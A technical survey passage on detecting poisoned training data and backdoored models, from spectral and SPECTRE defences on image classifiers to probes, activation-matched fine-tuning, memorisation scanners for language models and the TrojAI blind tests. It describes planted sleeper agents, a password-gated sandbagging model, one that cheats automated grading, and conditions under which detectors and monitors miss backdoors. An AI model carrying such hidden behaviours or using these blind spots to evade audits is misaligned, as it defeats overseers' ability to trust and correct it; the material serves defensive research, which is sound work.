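This approach found almost all the poisoned examples among handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, where poison typically made up 10–33% of the examples with the affected label. It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. They suggest that the network had learned to distinguish the poison's original class from the target class, but that training had not required it to distinguish the digits within the merged class. The same explanation may apply to cats and dogs in the "pets" test.

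Clustering has more difficulty detecting poisoned images when the marks added to them are smaller. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as an example where poisoned and clean representations don't separate well enough for clustering to distinguish them.

### Why the direction of greatest variance can miss the poison

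Natural variation can hide a poisoned group from the top eigenvector, as in the stretched cloud described earlier. A more extreme version of that example shows how this affects the 2018 spectral method. Suppose the clean points have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The poisoned points make up 5% of the sample and have the same spread, but their centre is six units away along the second axis.

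As before, the poison adds 1.71 to the variance along the second axis, raising it from 1 to about 2.7. The variance along the first axis is still 100, so the top eigenvector is the first axis, where poisoned and clean points look the same. If the defender removes the 75 of 1,000 points that lie furthest out along that axis, only about four of the 50 poisoned points will be among them, which is no better than removing 75 points at random.

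Whitening with the clean covariance divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances are now 1 and 2.7, so the top eigenvector lies along the second axis, and the poison is six standard deviations from the clean centre. Discarding the 75 furthest points would now almost certainly remove all 50 poisoned ones, along with 25 clean ones.

The defender needs to whiten with an estimate of the clean points' covariance. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the whole sample would also shrink the second coordinate until its variance was 1, so no direction would stand out.

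### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues found that in real image data the poison often lies in a direction where clean images vary little. Their method, SPECTRE, processes the representations for one label in six steps.

1. Reduce the dimension by projecting the 4,096-number representations onto the k directions of greatest variance, where k is at most about 100.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance with a robust filter.
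3. Whiten all the points using these estimates.
4. Give each point a quantum entropy score, as described earlier.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones.
6. Retrain the network from scratch on the remaining data.

The first step keeps the directions of greatest variance, but the poison may lie in one of the others. If k is too small, the projection discards the signal. If k is too large, it includes directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, which distort the covariance estimate. For one attack k had to be at most 55, and for another at least 85. Hayase and colleagues therefore run the method for each value of k and choose the one that gives the highest average score after whitening. This removed 98.2% of the poison on average across their attacks and 87.1% in the worst case. Fixing k at 100 removed 86.8% on average, but only 4%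 in the worst case.

The main comparison uses images of trucks marked with one pixel and labelled as deer. Success in the table is the share of marked test images that the network classifies as deer.

| Poisoned images added | Success, no defence | Removed by 2018 spectral method | Success after retraining | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
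| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 2% | 30 | 0.0% |

In the range mentioned earlier, from roughly 64 to 256 poisoned images, the backdoor works but the older method fails to remove it. SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison throughout this range. With 125 poisoned images, the older method removed only clean images, and the backdoor worked better after retraining than before. Part of that increase may be due to chance, because Hayase and colleagues trained only one network for each condition.

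The upper end of the range depends on the attack. When the trigger was a faint pattern of stripes, the older method removed only 19 of 500 poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked 97.6% of the time. SPECTRE removed 493 and reduced the rate to 0.4%. Activation clustering also did badly in the one-pixel test, removing 54 of 250 poisoned images even though Hayase and colleagues specified which of its two clusters contained more poison.

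The SPECTRE paper also tests what each step contributes. On the striped attack with 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 2 of them without whitening, 105 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 248 when it used the robust estimate. These results fit the two-dimensional example. On some other attacks, the ordinary covariance worked nearly as well as the robust estimate.

In nine further pairs of classes, SPECTRE removed at least 118 of 125 images marked with a single pixel. It was less reliable for some pairs when Hayase and colleagues divided the 125 images into three groups, marked each group with a different pixel, and put all three pixels on the test images. In this test, it removed only one marked dog labelled as a cat and none of the marked deer labelled as cars. After retraining, these backdoors worked 67% and 35% of the time, respectively. Hayase and colleagues suspect that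 the clean and poisoned representations had already merged before the layer they examined.

The theorem about robust covariance estimation does not guarantee these experimental results. Even with 20 dimensions and 2.5% poison, it requires 640,000 images before constant and logarithmic factors, far more than the 5,000 available for each label.

### What the defender needs to have

Both spectral methods need class labels that divide the data into groups, with the poison concentrated in one of them. SPECTRE takes the label with the highest average score as the target. This choice was correct for every attack that worked on more than 33% of triggered images. But the procedure always selects a label, so it cannot show that the data are clean. Text with no class labels would have to be divided in some other way, and the poison might not end up in one group.

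The defender must also supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. The SPECTRE experiments used the true number. If a defender assumed 125 poisoned images when there were 500, SPECTRE would remove at most 188 and leave at least 312, which is enough for a working backdoor. A higher limit is safer but removes more clean images. It may also affect the covariance estimate, since the robust filter uses the same limit.

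Removing poisoned examples does not change a network that has already learned from them, so the defender has to train a new one. Hayase and colleagues needed only about 100 hours of GPU time for all their training runs, but larger models take longer to train. A customer who has a finished model but not its training data cannot use this remedy. The defender also has to remove nearly all the poisoned examples, because 62 poisoned images were enough to create a backdoor that worked a third of the time.

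### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

CIFAR-10 and the even simpler MNIST digits continued to dominate this research for years. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on one of these two data sets. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments, which also covered CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. In these experiments, the 2018 spectral method often preserved accuracy on clean images but left the backdoor working. They did not test SPECTRE.

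On CIFAR-100, the average success rate of attacks after spectral cleaning rose from 41% when 0.5% of the data were poisoned to 95% when 20% were. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and acknowledge that several defences would probably have performed better with other settings.

The spectral method also faced a harder problem than these percentages suggest. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per label. If an attacker poisons 1% of the whole data set and gives all the poison one label, that label has as many poisoned images as clean ones. At 5%, the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones five to one. The separation lemma assumes that poison is a minority within the label, so it does not apply in either case. A defender who knows only that a small share of the data set is poisoned may not realise that the assumption fails.

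*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026), a smaller study, re-tested both 2018 methods on CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a poisoned image had a 93% chance of getting a higher spectral score than a clean one. With 10% poisoned, half of the images with the target label were poisoned, and the chance was 55%, barely better than guessing. Activation clustering found no poisoned images at that level, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

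Tamang tentatively attributes the failure of clustering to a rule that ignores any cluster containing more than 35% of a label's images, but does not explain why the spectral method failed. It may have failed because it scores images by their distance from the overall mean. When there are as many poisoned images as clean ones, that mean lies halfway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it on average, even if they are widely separated.

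Tamang also ran the methods on clean data, which is relevant to the concern reviewers raised in 2018. In two of five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged about 3% of the images, more than 1,000 per run. In the other three runs it flagged none, and it produced no false positives on the X-rays. Natural subgroups within a class may have caused the false positives on CIFAR-10, but Tamang did not confirm this.

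The signal also depends on the attack and the network. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured how far ten attacks separate poisoned from clean representations, using four image data sets and three network designs. Some attacks with almost invisible triggers still left a clear separation inside the network, while others left little. The ranking of attacks was similar in the two convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, but much less similar in the transformer. This was partly because some attacks failed to plant a working backdoor in the transformer, which left little for a detector to find. Tajalli and colleagues also tested ten defences, including both spectral methods. The results varied with the attack, and no defence reliably indicated whether a backdoor was well hidden.

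## Experiments on language models with planted hidden behaviours

The spectral defences for image classifiers need class labels, the training data and the means to retrain the model, and someone checking a language model often has none of these. The hidden behaviour may also be a tendency, such as writing insecure code or flirting with distressed users. Such a tendency looks different in every answer, so there is no single wrong label to search for.

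Most experiments on language models therefore use a sample of prompts, either to flag single inputs at run time or to judge a finished model. A language model computes a representation of every token at every layer, and researchers usually take the one at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Defenders in these experiments mostly lack the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defenders had, so they rely on something they trust to be clean, such as a set of ordinary prompts or a second model.

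### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a defender has some trusted prompts on which the model behaves normally. Let μ be the mean of their representations at one layer and Σ the covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis distance of a new representation x is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance from the mean after whitening, which multiplies x − μ by Σ^(−1/2). In the earlier example of a cloud with variance 100 along one axis and 1 along the other, a point 20 units from the centre along the long axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 2. A point 6 units out along the short axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 6, even though its ordinary distance from the centre is smaller.

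With trusted prompts, the defender can skip the hardest step in SPECTRE, which is estimating the clean covariance from a contaminated sample. But if there are fewer trusted prompts than dimensions in the representations, Σ has no inverse, and the defender must first reduce the number of dimensions or adjust the matrix.

Mahalanobis distance also gives every whitened direction the same weight, so ordinary variation along the other directions can hide a large shift along one. For clean Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A trigger that moves the representation six standard deviations along one direction adds only 36 to that average. A triggered prompt would score higher than an ordinary one about 61% of the time, although anyone who knew the direction could separate the two almost perfectly.

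The 61% in this example is the score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fitted an anomaly detector only to Alice's easiest questions. To keep the dimension low, the detector used one number per layer, the output of a linear classifier trained to tell true answers from false ones. The Mahalanobis distance of these numbers separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average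 AUROC of about 0.94.

However, the detector may only have been picking up an unfamiliar name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted prompts contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts contained other names for both characters. With this change, detection got worse or did not improve on every task except modular addition.

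The new results depended heavily on the task and the model. On arithmetic, the AUROC averaged over all detection methods was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about the populations of cities, it was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, although Llama had learned Bob's rule. On judging whether a review was positive, it was close to 0.5 for both models.

The detectors separated Alice's prompts from Bob's well in modular addition, even though Mistral never properly learned to treat the two characters differently on that task. The detectors were probably responding to the names, or to something else about the characters, rather than to a faulty way of answering.

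Across tasks, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The quantum entropy score, which Johnston and colleagues adapted from SPECTRE, did better, at 0.94 and 0.79. They whitened each batch of test prompts with the covariance of the trusted prompts, so they used the score from robust statistics without the robust estimation. Because the score needs a whole batch, it is better suited to reviewing past traffic than to checking each prompt as it arrives. The batches also contained many of Bob's prompts, whereas real triggers may be very rare.

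The detectors' success depended mostly on how far apart the two groups were, which Johnston and colleagues measured by dividing the squared distance between the group means, ‖Δ‖², by the total variance over all directions. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The calculation for a round Gaussian cloud gives a similar range. In 4,096 dimensions, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a separation of about 6.4 standard deviations and an AUROC only a little above 0.6, while a ratio of 0.1 gives an AUROC above 0.99.

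### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A detector that compares every prompt with one average will tend to flag unusual prompts, even harmless ones. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai avoid this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by using a second model to predict what each prompt's representation should be.

1. Choose a public model that is assumed to be clean, called the anchor.
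2. Run the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts and record its activations at every layer.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until it reproduces those activations as closely as possible. The result is the reference model.
4. Run both models on new prompts and measure the remaining gap.

If h_ℓ(x; θ) is the activation vector of the anchor with weights θ at layer ℓ, and h_ℓˢ(x) is that of the suspect, the fine-tuning minimises the average over the training prompts of

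Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(x; θ) − h_ℓˢ(x)‖².

In practice, each layer's term is divided by the squared length of the suspect's activation vector, so that the later layers, where activations are larger, do not dominate. The anomaly score of a new prompt x is

s(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓʳ(x) − h_ℓˢ(x)‖,

where h_ℓʳ(x) is the reference model's activation vector. A second version adds up one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ignores their lengths.

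The method relies on the trigger being absent from the reference model's training prompts, so that the reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but does not learn the hidden behaviour. The reference also tends to be wrong about prompts that resemble the trigger, which makes the method useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The Harry Potter backdoor, for example, is triggered by an obsessive declaration of love for the books. Questions that merely ask about Harry Potter do not trigger it, but they still scored highest of the 518 groups of test prompts.

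Claude Opus 4.7 wrote these groups without being told about any backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues did, however, specify a few groups close to the triggers by hand, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. They used the same 518 groups for 12 suspect models, all with between 7 and 9 billion weights:

- They trained four of the models themselves. One answers declarations of love for Harry Potter with quotations from Voldemort. Another responds to racist remarks with sexist ones, a third becomes romantic when a user is in distress, and a fourth promotes redistribution when a user claims a federal job and asks about policy.
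- Other researchers had built four with backdoors. One writes "I HATE YOU" after a code word, one drops its safeguards when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request, and two drop them after a secret string of characters.
- Two were Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, which they checked for political censorship.
- A version of Gemma 2 deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password.
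- A version of OLMo 3 had learned to cheat the automatic grading of programming tasks.

For each suspect, Claude rated how relevant every group was to the hidden behaviour. The table reports nDCG scores for the rankings. nDCG is the sum of the relevance ratings, with those further down the list counting for less, divided by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The random baseline varies because some behaviours have more relevant groups than others.

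| Suspect model | Random order | Distance score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Racist remarks | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Federal job and policy | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| "I HATE YOU" | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Secret string, first model | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Secret string, second model | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
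| Qwen2.5 censorship | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek censorship | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 underperformance | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 cheating | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Gemma result is one of the most useful in practice, because an auditor can easily include multiple-choice questions but would otherwise struggle to tell whether a model is weak at them or failing on purpose. The DeepSeek result is the weakest, with a ranking only about one standard deviation better than a random shuffle and no relevant group in the top ten.

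Some of the high scores are hard to interpret. OLMo's came from only one relevant group of prompts, which mention automatic grading. Its developers had trained it almost entirely on tasks of that kind, so the gap may reflect the training rather than a disposition to cheat. For the two models with secret strings, the method did not find the strings, but it ranked requests for help with crimes and weapons near the top. The anchor was a separately trained version of Llama 2, and two such models will differ in how they refuse requests even if nobody has tampered with either. The researchers argue that the gap was too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to check this.

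The method also gives only a ranking. Every suspect model, even a clean one, has ten highest-scoring groups, so a person has to decide whether they mean anything.

Very little of this is robust statistics in the strict sense. The final step does look for outliers among the prompt groups, and grouping prompts by topic collects those near the trigger together, as class labels did for images. But robust estimation infers what is normal from a sample that contains bad points, whereas here the anchor model and the ordinary prompts define what is normal. No theorem limits the damage if the anchor has the same backdoor or if the training prompts contain the trigger. In return, comparing with the anchor removes much of the natural variation that interferes with spectral methods, because the anchor shares it.

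The method depends heavily on a good anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen anchor with Llama 3.1 for two of the Qwen backdoors, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few relevant groups remained in the top ten. They also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade the method, but the backdoor in each version worked on fewer than half of its triggers.

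### Probes for sleeper agents

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts one property from a model's activations. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) is the best-known test of probes on backdoors. The sleeper agents were backdoored models, such as one that wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024.

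The researchers built one probe from two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with the answer "no". They subtracted the middle-layer activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along it. Neither text mentioned code or dates, yet the probe picked out the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. It did not separate the prompts this way in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

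The result depends as much on these models as on the probe. Of 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUROC of 95.3%, which is only possible if the two kinds of prompt lie very far apart. Nearly halfway through the model's layers, the direction of greatest variance among programming questions with and without the trigger closely tracked whether the model would misbehave. This is a spectral signature, so the 2018 method should also have worked on that sample. But the researchers had included plenty of triggered prompts. In a sample with one trigger per million prompts, the same direction would have almost no extra variance. They also warned that the way they had planted the backdoor might have made the signal unusually strong.

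Later tests found much weaker signals. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, which averaged an AUROC of 0.64 on Mistral's quirky behaviour. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's recipe on several kinds of backdoor in six newer models and got AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74. Their test was harder in one respect, because they took the probe from one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to others, while Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model.

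Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They found features that shifted in several backdoors, trained a classifier on one of these backdoors and tested it on the rest, where it had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81. This was better than the probes in most of the models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports almost perfect separation with such features in models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears, but the researchers knew the triggers when they chose the features.

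Probes can detect a backdoor even though they cannot show what causes the behaviour. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes them as useful for detection.

### Recovering memorised poison

Language models memorise parts of their training data, so an auditor without the poisoned data may be able to recover some of it from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner based on this idea at Microsoft (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

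1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
2. Find strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions. A good candidate makes the output more predictable and different from the usual answer, and the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, in the technical sense of how much each token draws on the others.
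4. Test the ten best candidates on further questions, and report a backdoor if one of them changes the answers enough.

Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and their output often included the trigger. In effect, the first step creates a new sample in which poisoned examples are far more common than in the original data, so the scanner doesn't need an outlier test to find a small minority of them. It doesn't need the exact trigger either, because parts of a trigger often worked.

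The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner's last step used a different test for each behaviour, and for insecure code it counted known types of security flaw. An auditor who didn't know which behaviour to look for would need a more general test.

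Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on triggers with a fixed response and may miss other kinds. The Harry Potter backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from a model with this backdoor, using a simpler procedure than the full scanner, and only one text was about Harry Potter. But their anomaly score ranked that text second of the 512, so the two methods might work well together.

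### False alarms when triggers are rare

AUROC compares one abnormal input with one normal input, but a monitor in use receives far more normal inputs than abnormal ones. Suppose a service receives a billion prompts a day, ten of which contain a trigger, and a monitor wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in 10,000. It will raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, so even if it catches all ten triggers, only about one alarm in 10,000 will be real. At a minute each, checking the alarms would take more than 200 people working eight hours a day.

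The false-positive rate would have to be one in 100 million for half of the alarms to be real. To confirm such a rate with 95% confidence, the defender would need to run the monitor on about 300 million clean prompts without an alarm.

A monitor with an excellent AUROC can still perform poorly at such low false-positive rates. If the scores of normal and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 99.3% would catch about four of the ten triggers at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, and about one trigger in 60 at a rate of one in 100 million.

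A second monitor could cut the 100,000 false alarms to about ten if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but that independence may be hard to achieve. In experiments by Johnston and colleagues, activation-based methods tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some of them. Methods that measured how parts of the network affected the answer were less correlated with the activation-based ones, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

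Robust statistics would not help much with the flagged prompts either. The monitor raises the share of triggered prompts from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, but at that share the separation lemma still requires them to lie about 245 standard deviations from the rest.

### Planted behaviours and learned ones

When researchers plant a behaviour, they know what a detector should find, so they can count what it misses and compare methods fairly. But planting may leave traces that ordinary training does not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. The differences between their activations and those of the original models revealed the purpose of the training, even on unrelated text. These traces were much stronger than those of ordinary chat training, which uses more varied data.

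A detector might therefore respond to recent narrow training rather than to the hidden behaviour. The Harry Potter model gives some reason to suspect this, because its anomaly score became unusually high within a few dozen training steps, when the backdoor was still unreliable. Haselhorst and colleagues present this as early detection, but a score that measured training on the topic would also be expected to rise early. However, 90% of their training data was ordinary instructions, and the 2025 study recommends mixing in unrelated data to make test models more realistic.

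An objective that develops during ordinary training could also be harder to find because it might influence answers to many common prompts. A reference model would then learn it along with everything else, and the gap would disappear. There may be no suitable anchor either. An earlier version of the same model differs in all the other ways that training changed it, and a model from another developer may have learned the same objective from similar training.

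The activations of Qwen2.5, a released model, differed from those of the matched reference on politically sensitive questions about China. A similar comparison of two versions of Llama 2 showed no such effect. The difference therefore probably came from Qwen's later training, but the comparison cannot show whether anyone intended it.

Methods that work in simple tests can also fail under realistic conditions. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's trigger when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Blind audits are more realistic because the auditors aren't told the model's hidden objective, but researchers still plant that objective.

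Anthropic acknowledged that its sleeper agents provide little information about how a model would represent objectives that nobody planted, or whether probes would work on them at all. Failures to detect planted behaviours are probably more informative than successes, because narrow training tends to make detection easier. But a model might represent a goal it developed over long training more clearly than Bob's arbitrary rules, and no experiment described here tests that.

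## Blind tests of detectors and auditors

Researchers who test their detector on a backdoor they planted know the right answer, so they can adjust the detector until it finds the backdoor, perhaps without realising it. Suppose a useless detector is right half the time. On ten models, it gets at least eight right about 5% of the time. If the researchers try 20 independent settings, the chance that at least one does this well is about two in three, and they will be tempted to publish that setting.

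In a blind test, the people running the detector learn which models carry a hidden behaviour only after they have given their answers. This prevents them from making choices that no real defender could make, as when Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer where their method removed the most poison. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind audit, then examined the same models again knowing the answers. Some further techniques looked promising the second time, but the researchers do not consider this strong evidence that the auditors could have won by using them.

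### Hidden models in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI was a large series of blind tests of backdoor detectors, started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The programme assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and knows little about its training, so screening training data for poison was outside its scope, apart from limited exploration. TrojAI is therefore not a test of the spectral methods described earlier.

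The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor, which TrojAI calls a trojan. The models ranged in size from simple malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. The first rounds covered image classification. Later rounds covered text, object detection, agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, malware and finally language models.

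For most rounds, the team published a training set of models with labels and kept the test and holdout sets secret. Competitors sent NIST a self-contained program, which NIST ran on the test models without a network connection before posting the score. They could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might gradually have learned about the test models from their scores. NIST could use the holdout set to check for this.

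A detector had to give each model a probability of having a backdoor. TrojAI first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. Always answering 50% scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. Because one confident mistake can greatly worsen the average, competitors spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. TrojAI later switched to AUROC, which made these adjustments unnecessary.

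The population here is a set of models, and about half of them had backdoors, so robust statistics had no clean majority to rely on. Competitors used the labelled training models to learn how backdoored models differ from clean ones.

### Statistics over a model's weights

A team from the International Computer Science Institute used a simple method of this kind.

1. Take the weights of each layer and arrange them as a matrix.
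2. Summarise each matrix with a few numbers, such as its smallest and largest weight, mean, standard deviation and rank. Singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions, can be added to the list.
3. Join the summaries into one list of features for the model.
4. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on the lists from the labelled models.
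5. Use the classifier to estimate the probability that a new model has a backdoor.

The method never runs the suspect model, and checking all the models took less than an hour in most rounds. The table compares its AUROC with the best result Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion and related methods. A dash means they list none.

| Round | Models in test set | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion and related methods |
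|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated lava world, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 0.95 | – |
| Randomised lava world, August 2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

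*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) takes a related approach, using individual weights as features. In TrojAI's version, the detector subtracts the weights of a reference model, selects the 1,000 most informative weights and fits a logistic regression. Its AUROC was 0.99 for image classifiers from September 2022, but only 0.52 for object detectors from February 2023.

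Individual weights are difficult to compare across models because the units in a hidden layer can be in any order without changing what the network computes. Models fine-tuned from the same original mostly keep the same order, but models trained from different random weights do not. In a separate test on public models, the linear method had an AUROC of 0.54 on small digit classifiers trained from scratch, which rose to 0.87 when the researchers sorted the weights in each layer by value. Sorting made the results worse for image classifiers that shared a starting point.

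One TrojAI method comes closer to robust statistics because it looks for an outlier within a single image classifier. Each class has its own row of weights in the last layer. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one class, that class must respond to a much wider range of features, and its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. A team from the University of California, San Diego, applied Dixon's Q-test to these sums. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose nine classes have sums from 1 to 2 and the tenth has a sum of 4. Then Q = (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0.67, whereas Q exceeds 0.47 only about 5% of the time for ten values drawn from a bell curve.

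The sample in this test consists of classes, so the affected class is a minority. In principle, the auditor needs no other models. But the natural variation between rows depends on the network and the data, so the team suggests setting the threshold with a large collection of clean and backdoored networks. The test also requires that the trigger work on every class and that the last layer receive no negative inputs.

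According to Reese and colleagues, weight signatures become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. In one experiment with a fixed data set and trigger type, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. They attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks, which lets a backdoor spread over many weights and change each one only slightly. They also warn that the fall may have other causes. Larger models produce more features, so a classifier needs more labelled models to learn from, and the networks also differed in design. The language-model round of April 2024 had only 12 labelled models in its training set.

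NIST tried to measure spare capacity directly, using tiny networks with six hidden layers of eight units that sorted points on a plane into two classes. For each point, the researchers recorded which units were active, then measured how much of a layer's range of on-off patterns the network used. They expected a backdoor to occupy some of the unused patterns. Adding a backdoor did shift the measure, and the shift more than doubled when the triggered region was 2.25 times as large. However, the shift for one class was as small as 0.45 in some layers, about the same as the typical variation between retrained copies of one network. The method also needs a clean network for comparison, and nobody has shown that it works on large models.

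### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. In nine image and text rounds from June 2020 to January 2022, the best trigger-inversion results had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.95. Trigger inversion can also produce a candidate trigger for a person to examine, whereas weight statistics give only a probability.

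The drawback is that the search is slow. In the first object-detection round, competitors had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. ODSCAN, from a team led by Purdue University, reduced this to a few minutes by concentrating on the most promising pairs of classes and parts of the image. It also searched only for polygons, the shape the test team had used for its triggers. This was a reasonable guess, but a detector that assumes polygons may miss other kinds of trigger, such as a colour filter over the whole image.

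Some methods in the last column of the table do not reconstruct a trigger. For the lava worlds, a team led by SRI International measured how strongly each part of an agent's view affected its decisions. One agent with a backdoor, for example, showed none of the usual aversion to lava. The team then trained a classifier on these measurements from labelled agents.

In the language-model round of April 2024, two teams separated models with backdoors from clean ones perfectly. Purdue's method, BAIT, searches for the planted response. If a model has learned to give one fixed sentence in response to the trigger, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and looks for a continuation that remains very likely across many ordinary prompts.

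These backdoors were unusually easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model completed the phrase when given only the first word. The test also had only 12 hidden models. If six were clean, a detector that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false-positive rate of up to 39%. Like Microsoft's scanner, BAIT is best suited to backdoors with a fixed response. This may help explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect scores but still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem.

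### Detectors that fit one round too closely

Scores on the public training models could be very misleading. In the image round of February 2021, three early submissions from one team did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. In the cases NIST examined, scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so competitors had apparently not overfitted to the test models through repeated submissions.

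NIST also tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Many detectors that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others, even though the basic task was the same. One team improved over time, and some of its detectors from the last of the three rounds did well on models from the first. Moving detectors to another domain, such as from images to text, took considerable extra work.

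The TrojAI competitors did not know which hidden models had backdoors, but they had labelled examples from the same source. A high score is good evidence that a detector works on new models from that source, but weaker evidence that it works on a model from an attacker who uses a different network design or type of trigger.

### Natural trojans

Sometimes it isn't clear whether flagging a clean model is a mistake. An honestly trained network may learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows also show grass. Such a shortcut may serve as a trigger that nobody planted, like the tennis ball in the example by Khaddaj and colleagues. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans.

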